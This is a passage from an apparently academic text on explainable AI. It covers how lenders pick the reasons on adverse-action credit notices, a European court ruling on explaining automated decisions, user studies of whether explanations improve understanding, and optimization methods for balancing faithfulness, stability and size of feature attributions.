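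Nair and colleagues treat the reference as the lender's choice. A common practice is to use values near the best possible ones, but they find a percentile such as the median more reasonable. For the applicant, the best reference is the nearest point at which the model would approve them, because it shows the smallest changes that would have been enough. A lender could also restrict the search to features the applicant can change. However, the exact position of the threshold in the data is uncertain, and a reference that differs for every applicant is harder to explain to many customers.

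Comment 5 in the CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. In the other, it uses the average of all applicants. They can lead to different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for utilization:

| | Credit history | Utilization | Largest shortfall |
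|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 | – |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 45 | Utilization (15 points) |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 50 | Credit history (25 points) |

Both answers accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the CFPB accepts both methods. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the principal reason.

### Two reasons out of four

Deciding how to treat interactions is harder than choosing the reference. Shanklin and colleagues show this with an invented applicant who has four problems. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments ("delinquency") add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The applicant's log-odds are therefore 9.5 above the reference.

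The lender calculates credit history's share by averaging its effect over all the orders in which the factors could switch. Credit history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it switches before utilization and 4 in the half where it switches after, so its share is 2. Utilization's share is also 2, for the same reason. Delinquency's share is still 3 and that of inquiries is still 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

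Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization alone would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either problem listed in the notice. If the utilization figure came from a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The tests from the highlighted-words example, which remove or keep the selected features, also give conflicting results for this notice. Here, removing a factor means replacing the applicant's value with the reference's. The table shows the results of both tests for every possible pair of reasons. Higher numbers are better in every column.

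| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Fall in the score when these factors are removed | Score above the reference when only these factors are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and either credit history or utilization | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Inquiries and either credit history or utilization | 2.25 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 2 | 4 | 4 |

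If the reasons are meant to be the factors the denial depended on most, the lender should list delinquency and one of the interacting factors. If they are meant to be enough by themselves to produce a high risk score, delinquency and inquiries are the better pair. The Shapley ranking happens to match the second pair.

Adding a third reason doesn't end the disagreement. Removing delinquency, inquiries and credit history closes the whole gap of 9.5, so this set does best on the removal test. But when only these three are kept, they add 5.5, while delinquency, credit history and utilization together add 7. The Shapley ranking now agrees with the removal test on delinquency and inquiries, but credit history and utilization tie for third place with a share of 2 each.

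Both tests give 9.5 when all four reasons are included, so the measures conflict only because the notice is short, as with the highlighted words. A lender could list all four and still follow the CFPB's advice on length. A lender whose model had ten interacting factors could not list them all and follow that advice, and would have to decide what a reason is supposed to mean.

### What the requirement leaves open

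Shanklin and colleagues use such cases to argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Before anyone can test an explanation for it, they have to make three choices:

- What does the explanation claim? A list of reasons, like a set of highlights, might claim dependence or sufficiency.
- Which comparisons test the claim? The lender has to choose the reference and decide which factors to replace together.
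- How do the results combine into one score? The lender might use an average or a correlation, for example.

They rewrote eight existing measures in this form, including infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and showed that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They then did the same for the selection rule of Nair and colleagues. In the resulting test, the tester replaces many different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, each time recording how far the score falls and what share of the reasons in the notice was in the group. A notice does well if the two numbers rise and fall together. With suitable weights for groups of different sizes, this correlation ranks notices of equal length in the same order as the average Shapley value of their reasons. A lender that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values is therefore committed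 to one particular measure of faithfulness, even if it hasn't considered the others.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for why the measures disagree. They reject the idea that the measures are imperfect instruments for the same quantity, like two thermometers with slightly different readings, because the measures would disagree even without any error, as they do in the table of pairs. They also reject the idea that researchers disagree about what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness, because all eight measures are based on how the model's score responds to changed inputs.

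The researchers' argument against rival ideas is weaker, because their framework admits only measures of that kind. They mention another possible view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. A supporter of that view would not accept any of the eight measures as sufficient. The researchers limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models. The conclusion is convincing within those limits, and it is enough for credit notices, where the practical question is which comparison to make.

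They decide that question by looking at the form of the notice, the rules about its content and the purposes it serves. All three favor a reference near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender declined an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. The first method in comment 5 does this by using applicants who just passed. Such a reference also serves the notice's educational purpose, because applicants want to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their simulated example doesn't use one. The law supports using one but doesn't require it, since comment 5 also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

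For interactions, the same considerations conflict. Splitting a joint effect makes the shares add up to the gap of 9.5. If the lender instead credited both credit history and utilization with the full 4, the shares would add up to 13.5. But a notice doesn't have to contain any shares. Under comment 3, the lender need not even describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so the rule gives no reason to prefer numbers that add up. The educational purpose is a reason to name the factors whose correction would help most, and here the split hides them.

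Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes also fails. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor is ranked as having no effect, even though the two cause the penalty. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to justify how those values divide the result among factors as a way of choosing what to disclose, but they propose no rule of their own.

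Grouping features would partly solve the problem. If the lender treated credit history and utilization as one factor, its share would be 4 and it would come first in the notice. But Nair and colleagues grouped features because those features measured the same thing, and credit history and utilization don't. The applicant also would not learn that correcting either one is enough.

### A European court on formulas

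European Union law imposes a different duty. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low.

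The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Like the printout of weights in the pneumonia example, the formula would be accurate but useless to the customer. She needs to understand the explanation because she has a right to contest the decision. The explanation must also reflect what was "actually applied", so a simple one that misrepresents the assessment would not be enough either.

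The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This approach would change which factors the invented applicant with four problems hears about. Suppose her score is 3.5 above the threshold. Correcting either credit history or utilization alone lowers it by 4, which leads to approval. Correcting delinquency alone lowers it by only 3, and correcting inquiries alone by only 2.5, so neither reverses the decision. If the lender told her only about single changes that would lead to approval, it would name credit history and utilization, the two factors that the Shapley notice leaves out. If her score were 4.5 above the threshold, no single change would be enough, and the lender would have to describe combinations, making the explanation longer again.

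## Two experiments on what users understand from explanations

Nair and colleagues expected applicants to find five factors easier to understand than ten features, but they never showed a notice to an applicant. To test such an expectation, researchers first have to decide what counts as understanding. They mostly use six kinds of measure:

| Measure | What participants do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
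| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output | Whether they know the model's rule or have only learned a shortcut |
| Time on task | Answer questions while a clock runs | Whether slow participants were confused or just careful |
| Task success | Do a task with the model's help | Whether they succeeded because of the explanation or because of what they already knew |
| Detection of model errors | Depart from the model's output when it is wrong | Whether they saw the error or distrust the model in general |
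| Verbal description | Say what rule they think the model follows | Knowledge they can use but can't put into words |
| Self-reported ratings | Say how clear or helpful the explanation was | Whether they understood it |

Forward simulation results depend on whether participants can see the explanation while they predict. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, warn that a visible explanation can reveal the output. If explanations used the code of commas and periods from the restaurant example, people could predict perfectly without learning anything about the model. Colin and colleagues therefore showed explanations while participants were learning and hid them during the test.

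None of the six measures directly tests whether people know what an explanation leaves out. Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, planned a study to test this. In their example, a lender attributes a refusal to the applicant's income of €42,000. Participants then say whether raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision, choosing from "true", "false", "can't say" and "don't know". The explanation doesn't mention repayments, so someone who understands its limits should choose "can't say". The study would also ask participants how confident they were, to separate those who are confidently wrong from those who know they are guessing.

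### Working memory and the size of an explanation

Beckh and colleagues tied compactness to the few "chunks" that working memory can hold. The idea comes from *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956), which compared how many items of different kinds people could repeat after hearing them once. They managed about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words drawn from a list of 1,000, even though five such words contain about 50 bits of information and nine binary digits contain only 9. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, and hardly depends on how much information each one contains.

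People can therefore remember more by forming larger chunks. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to regroup binary digits and rename the groups, for instance remembering 101 as 5. After five to ten minutes of study, everyone could repeat longer sequences, but the gain was smaller than Smith and Miller had expected. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller inferred that the translation has to be almost automatic, because someone still working out one group will miss part of the next.

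Miller suspected that the number seven was partly a coincidence, and later estimates are lower. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan (2010) puts the central memory limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit.

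This research explains why a program can't measure compactness just by counting words. "Utilization" in a credit notice is one chunk for a loan officer, but an applicant who has never seen the term must also keep its definition in mind. An explanation can still contain more than four items, because the reader of a notice can look at it again, whereas Miller's participants had to remember what they had heard. The limit applies to how many parts a reader can combine at once, and exceeding it may slow the reader down rather than cause errors.

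### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this cost for explanations made of if-then rules. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. One rule was that a calm alien, or one who was grumpy in rainy weather, should get dairy or vegetables. Participants answered three kinds of question about such rules:

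- In simulation questions, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules.
- In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted.
- In counterfactual questions, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's output, how often the same conditions reappeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. The researchers either named the combination and defined it at the top or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. The table shows how many seconds each additional rule, term, repetition or new concept added to the time taken to answer correctly.

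| One more... | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |

New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings. Rules and output terms had statistically significant effects in only one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either. An engineer who wants to shorten an explanation should therefore look for concepts to remove before cutting lines.

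Participants were slower when the researchers named the concepts than when they wrote the combinations out in full, by about 8 seconds in the recipe setting and 13 seconds in the medical one. This seems to contradict Miller, since a name should turn several conditions into one chunk. But participants first saw each name in the question, so they had no chance to learn to translate it automatically. Lage and colleagues suggest another reason, that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Introducing technical terms to simplify an explanation can therefore make it slower to use.

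None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think is why the effects appeared in response time instead. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 52 to 70 of the 150 people recruited for each experiment. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules. More complex explanations might produce many more errors among the people who were excluded.

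Participants mostly rated explanations as harder to use when they took longer to respond. Ratings might therefore be an easy substitute for timing, although these participants were online workers who earned more per hour when they finished quickly, so they may have disliked slow questions for that reason.

The rules did not come from a real model, so Lage and colleagues could measure only how well people used an explanation, not whether using it helped them judge a model.

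### A visible model that people could predict but not correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a real model of apartment prices in New York City. It was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the numbers the model multiplied by, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. For others, the model was a black box that showed only its prediction.

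All participants saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the two versions of the model made the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model. When participants could see the model, the explanation was perfectly faithful, because the numbers on the screen were the model itself.

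The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, each person with a model went through the following steps for twelve new ones:

1. Look at the apartment's features and guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction.
3. Estimate the actual selling price.

Two distances measure the results:

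simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own price estimate|

Suppose the model predicts $1 million for an apartment. A participant guesses that the model will predict $800,000, then estimates the apartment's price at $900,000. The simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000. A small simulation error shows that the participant can anticipate the model's prediction, while a small deviation shows that the participant follows it. Following the prediction is good only when it is about right.

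As the researchers had predicted in their first preregistered hypothesis, people who saw the two-feature model's numbers had the smallest simulation errors. The results did not support the second hypothesis, that these people would also follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. Their deviation from the model's predictions did not differ significantly from that of people who had the eight-feature black box, although they reported slightly more confidence in the model. In every group, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

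The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would catch a large mistake. The model gave too much weight to bathrooms and did not account for the number of bedrooms. For one apartment, the researchers made up a combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the two-feature model's predicted price by $700,000. Everyone who had a model gave higher estimates than people without one. Those who could see how the model worked gave the worst estimates, staying closer to its inflated prediction than people with a black-box model did.

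Three more experiments tested possible reasons for this. The last column of the table compares people who saw the model's numbers with people who had a black box, for apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Correction of the model's mistake when its numbers were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Worse |
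| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for a price estimate before people met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Dropped the step of guessing the prediction, and warned half the participants about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

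Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Attributing the black box's predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model made no significant difference either.

### Why easier prediction did not help people find mistakes

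A person can predict the model's output just by applying its rule, but noticing that the rule has gone wrong also requires knowing something about apartments and thinking to use that knowledge. The figure "$350,000 per bathroom" doesn't show that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom home.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two mechanisms that may have kept people from using what they knew. One is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who could see the numbers in the model had guessed its prediction well, so the price on their screen was inflated. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they had guessed too low, and having this lower number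 on the screen helped them estimate the price.

The other proposed mechanism is information overload, in which the numbers distract people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this more than anchoring. Participants in that experiment didn't guess the model's prediction, so no such guess could act as an anchor, yet those who saw the numbers still did worse. A message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved the estimates, and the groups no longer differed significantly.

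This is good evidence that people overlooked the odd layout, but weaker evidence that information overload was the cause, since the warning would have helped inattentive people whatever had distracted them. Participants in that experiment saw only the two-feature model, which isn't much information. They may have stopped looking closely because a rule they could follow seemed trustworthy.

Overload is more plausible for the eight-feature model. In an unplanned analysis of the groups with a model, the people who saw all eight features with their numbers made the largest errors in predicting the model's estimates, strayed furthest from those estimates on ordinary apartments, and were the least accurate at estimating prices themselves. They would have done better without their explanation, even though it was as faithful and complete as an explanation can be.

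The experiments involved one model, one task and laypeople who worked online for a few dollars. The two-feature model may also have looked crude to participants who could see six features it ignored. Experts with more time might benefit from seeing the model's numbers, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. They noticed from the numbers that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they say that designing the apartment would have been harder with a black box.

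They suggest warning users like their participants about unusual cases, asking them for an estimate before showing the model, or hiding the model's numbers until they ask for them. Experiment 4 gives some support for the warnings and experiment 3 for asking for an estimate first, but they did not test hiding the numbers.

### Heatmaps that were right by a known amount

The apartment experiments always used faithful explanations and varied only their presentation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation's appearance constant and varied its accuracy, which they call correctness.

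Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. According to Baer and colleagues, three such studies found that wrong explanations made people perform worse, for example at identifying birds with an AI system's help. But those studies measured how well the person and the system performed together, so people may have trusted the system too much or too little without misunderstanding it. The tasks also let participants rely on their own eyes or logic.

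To prevent this, Baer and colleagues used abstract curves. Each curve had 200 points and went up and down at random. They added either a peak or a valley, 30 points long, somewhere along each curve. The simulated AI assigned curves with the added peak to class A and curves with the added valley to class B. The random part had bumps of similar size, so it was hard to tell without help which bump mattered.

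The help was a heatmap that marked the region the AI had used. In the most accurate version, the marked region matched the added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the true region. At 70 percent, it covered 21 of the 30 points and another 9 points next to them. All versions had the same amount of added noise and smoothing, so participants couldn't tell a good heatmap from a bad one by its appearance. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

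The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and assigned each to one of the four versions. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and learned the right answer after each. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern afterwards |
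|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The averages don't show that scores were split among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 percent overlap, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly. Less accurate heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

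Heatmaps with 70 percent overlap were almost useless even though they still marked most of the peak, possibly because a shifted region contains one side of the peak and some of the curve beyond it, which can look like a rising or falling trend. Some participants did say that the AI used trends. They may have described what the heatmap marked quite accurately but still learned the wrong rule.

### The planned comparisons

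Baer and colleagues preregistered five comparisons and ran two tests for each. The first checked whether accuracy was lower with the less accurate heatmap. The second checked whether they could rule out a fall of .10 or more, equivalent to two extra errors in 20 predictions. They needed the second test because failing to detect a fall doesn't show that there was none.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion of Baer and colleagues |
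|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% to 55% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

The comparison between 100 and 85 percent failed both tests. The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly three predictions in 20. Scores in these two groups varied so much that about 50 people per group were too few to decide. This matters in practice because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

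"Meaningful reduction" means that accuracy fell and that the researchers couldn't rule out a fall of .10 or more. They did not show that any fall was that large.

Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent, below which further errors no longer matter. The evidence for this is weak, because a steady decline that stops at chance level would look much the same. The first two steps down were about equally large and left accuracy at .544, so a further fall of .10 would have taken it to .444, which is worse than guessing. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a heatmap with 55 percent overlap is worse than none.

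### Three measures that disagreed

Participants also described the pattern they thought the AI used, and two researchers compared each description with the true rule. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named local peaks or valleys, and 31 named something else, such as an overall trend. Of the 23 people who had predicted at least 16 curves correctly, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

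It is unclear why some people predicted well but named the wrong pattern. They may have learned to match shapes under the heatmap with classes without learning the rule, or they may have known the rule but lacked the words for it. The coding was also somewhat lenient, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. This may be why slightly more people named the right pattern at 85 percent overlap than at 100 percent, although only 8 of the 17 who named it at 85 percent predicted at least 16 curves correctly.

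Ratings were the least informative measure. Participants rated five statements, such as whether they understood how the AI worked. The correlations between these ratings and accuracy were between .28 and .43 among people with fully correct heatmaps, and mostly near zero in the other groups. Accuracy was close to chance at 70 and 55 percent overlap, yet 40 percent of participants in the first group and 37 percent in the second agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59 percent of those with fully correct heatmaps.

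This finding is a problem for engineers who test explanations by asking users whether they understood them. Users' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat informative when the explanation was accurate but almost uninformative when it was not, and users can't tell which kind they have. The finding also supports the order of testing that Beckh and colleagues proposed, because good ratings are hardly evidence of understanding until an engineer has checked that the explanations match the model.

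### Studies that found no link

Baer and colleagues found that accuracy helped, at least in part of the range they tested. Several earlier studies compared existing explanation methods and found little or no relation between faithfulness scores and human performance.

In the largest of these studies, Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three sets of images. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it classified leaves that laypeople can't tell apart. The third consisted of photos from ImageNet, and the model had misclassified half of them. Participants studied images with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its output for new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues divided their accuracy by that of people who had never seen a heatmap:

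utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

For example, in the first session, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps of huskies and wolves were right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for people without heatmaps. This gives a utility of 1.39, where 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. The average utility over three sessions was 1.34.

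| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image and records the change in output) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that contains no information about the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

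Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves and the least useful for ImageNet, where no method helped. None of the faithfulness measures that Colin and colleagues computed predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, were better predictors. This fits the husky task, where users only need to notice that the bright region is snow. For a misclassified photo, a bright region on the object shows which part of the image the model used but not what it mistook the object for.

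Baer and colleagues describe two similar results. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relation between such scores and how well people and an AI system classified images together. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmap marked the wrong place, presumably because they recognized the object themselves. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap using users' ratings, tests of understanding and computed scores, and found that the best kind depended on the measure.

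These studies don't show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because the methods they compared also differ in other ways. A gradient map has bright pixels scattered over the image, while Grad-CAM produces one smooth blob. Suppose every 10 points of faithfulness add 2 points to users' accuracy, but a scattered map lowers it by 10 points. Starting from 50 percent, users of a scattered map with a faithfulness of 80 would reach 50 + 16 − 10 = 56 percent, and users of a smooth map with a faithfulness of 60 would reach 50 + 12 = 62 percent. The less faithful map would lead to higher accuracy even though faithfulness helped in both cases. Colin and colleagues compared only six methods, too few to separate the effect of faithfulness from that of scatter.

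A real link might also fail to show up for other reasons. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods' faithfulness scores often differed only slightly. Tomsett and colleagues tested such measures on single images and found the scores noisy. A noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the property it is meant to measure matters a great deal.

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by shifting a single region and changing nothing else. Their experiment is better evidence that faithfulness can improve understanding, but it covers a narrower case. They measured overlap with a region they had planted, while most researchers score real methods with perturbation tests. Nobody has shown that 85 percent overlap corresponds to any given score on those tests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* excluded studies with a simulated AI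 because real models and explanation methods have limitations that a simulation lacks. It also excluded studies whose participants had no relevant knowledge. The experiment with curves would not count as evidence about doctors by those criteria.

The two experiments suggest that more faithful explanations help people predict a model within some range of accuracy, but that many people can't predict it even with a perfectly faithful explanation. They also suggest that people who can predict a model don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. An engineer therefore can't assume that an explanation with a good faithfulness score will work well for users, or that users who do well at forward simulation will also detect the model's errors.

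The experiment with curves also leaves out the situation in which a faithful explanation matters most. The simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the curve. In the pneumonia example, the model has learned something false, and the doctor has to notice this from a faithful explanation. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the model and of the explanation separately to see whether users notice such errors. The apartment with three bathrooms is a small version of that case. The price per bathroom faithfully described a bad rule, and people who could see it corrected the model less than those who couldn't.

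## Choosing the balance between accuracy, stability and size by optimization

An explanation that helps people predict a model's behavior may not help them find its mistakes, so an engineer may want to adjust the explanation to the user's task. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, propose a way to do this for feature attributions. They measure each property with a loss, a number that is 0 when the explanation is perfect in that respect. The engineer sets a weight for each loss, and a program finds the attributions with the lowest weighted total.

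### A price for each feature shown

A small example needs only two losses, one for faithfulness and one for size. Suppose the exact attributions for three features are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The engineer sets a price λ for each feature shown and minimizes

total = sum of (shown attribution − exact attribution)² + λ × number of features shown

Leaving a feature out sets its attribution to 0, which adds the square of its original attribution to the error. Showing the feature adds λ to the total, so a feature stays only if its squared attribution is greater than λ. The squared attributions of the three features are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the totals, with the lowest for each λ in bold.

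| Features shown | Error | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | **0.015** | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.11** | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.15 | **0.20** |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The penalty per feature is meaningful only relative to the model's units. If the same model gave its output in cents instead of dollars, every attribution would be 100 times as large, and the optimization would keep all three features at any of these penalties. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative called effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps the loss within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the effective complexity here is two features. A limit on the error is probably easier to justify to a user than a penalty per feature.

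Tadesse and colleagues penalize the sum of the absolute attributions instead of the number of features, because a program can minimize that sum more efficiently. This also changes the attributions that remain. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the best attributions in the example are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The explanation again includes two features, but both attributions are now too low, and the error is 0.03 instead of 0.01.

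### Four losses and their weights

The full method uses four properties. Tadesse and colleagues call continuity "robustness", and they add smoothness, which concerns the features of a single input.

| Property | Loss | When it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared distance between the attributions and the model's gradient | The attributions equal the gradient |
| Continuity | Squared distance between the explanations of two inputs, times how similar the inputs are | Similar inputs get identical explanations |
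| Smoothness | Squared difference between the attributions of two features, times how similar the features are | Neighboring pixels get identical attributions |
| Complexity | Sum of the absolute attributions | Every attribution is 0 |

The program adds up each loss over all inputs and minimizes

total = λ₁ × faithfulness loss + λ₂ × continuity loss + λ₃ × smoothness loss + λ₄ × complexity loss

An explanation that assigns an attribution of 0 to every feature of every input is perfect on the last three losses. Only the faithfulness loss connects the result to the model, so its weight must not be 0.

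Tadesse and colleagues point out that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Even for a linear model, such an explanation doesn't always exist. The three attributions in the first example could come from a linear model, and faithfulness and size still conflicted.

The engineer also has to choose the losses themselves. As an alternative measure of faithfulness, the researchers multiply each attribution by the feature's value and check whether the sum equals the model's output. For a model that computes x², the gradient at x = 1 is 2, but this measure requires an attribution of 1, because 1 × 1 = 1. In this example, an attribution that is perfect on one measure is therefore half or double the value the other requires.

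### Conflicts within the trustworthiness group

Faithfulness and continuity are both trustworthiness properties, but they can conflict with each other. The exact slope of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 2.2 at x = 1.1. A perfectly stable explanation gives the same number at both points, so it must be wrong at one of them at least. If faithfulness has a weight of 1, the best compromises are:

| Weight of continuity | Explanation at x = 1 | Explanation at x = 1.1 | Faithfulness loss | Continuity loss |
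|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Extremely large | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 0 |

An engineer following Beckh and colleagues' procedure would meet this conflict in step 4, before any user has seen the explanation. The procedure has no rule for resolving it.

In this example the model's behavior changes between the two points, which is a reason to prefer the exact slopes. But people often apply an explanation to similar cases. Someone who learns that the slope is 2 at x = 1 and assumes it is also 2 at x = 1.1 is off by 0.2, while someone who learns the compromise value of 2.1 is off by 0.1 at either point.

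Faithfulness and stability don't always conflict. Subhash and colleagues cite a proof by Yeh and colleagues that, under some assumptions, averaging explanations over nearby inputs can make them both more faithful and more stable. They also describe another conflict within this group of properties, found by Balagopalan and colleagues, between average faithfulness and homogeneity. Making explanations equally faithful for all groups of people can lower their overall faithfulness. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to maximize faithfulness for the group with the worst explanations.

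### How the program finds the best explanation

If the engineer knows in advance which inputs need explanations, the program can optimize all the explanations together. For most of the losses, this joint optimization is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that has squared terms and can be solved efficiently.

The task is harder when inputs arrive one at a time, because the explanation of a new input should resemble those of its neighbors, which in turn depend on their own neighbors. Tadesse and colleagues solve this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from noisy measurements at some points. Here the function is the explanation, and the measurements are the model's gradients at sampled inputs. The weights for continuity and smoothness determine how similar the method makes neighboring values. The researchers proved that, under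 certain conditions, the estimate approaches the best possible explanation as the number of sampled inputs grows. This version covers faithfulness, continuity and smoothness but not complexity.

### What ordinary attribution methods leave implicit

Tadesse and colleagues tested their method on eight formulas with three inputs each, such as a sum of cubes or of exponentials. They compared it with LIME, SmoothGrad and two methods that aim for several properties, AGG and MOFAE. AGG mixes explanations from other methods. MOFAE uses a random search to produce a collection of good compromises, but the user can't request a particular one.

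For most of the formulas, only the new method covered the whole range of best compromises between faithfulness and continuity, where neither property can be improved without worsening the other. AGG could not do better than the explanations it mixed, and MOFAE often missed part of the range.

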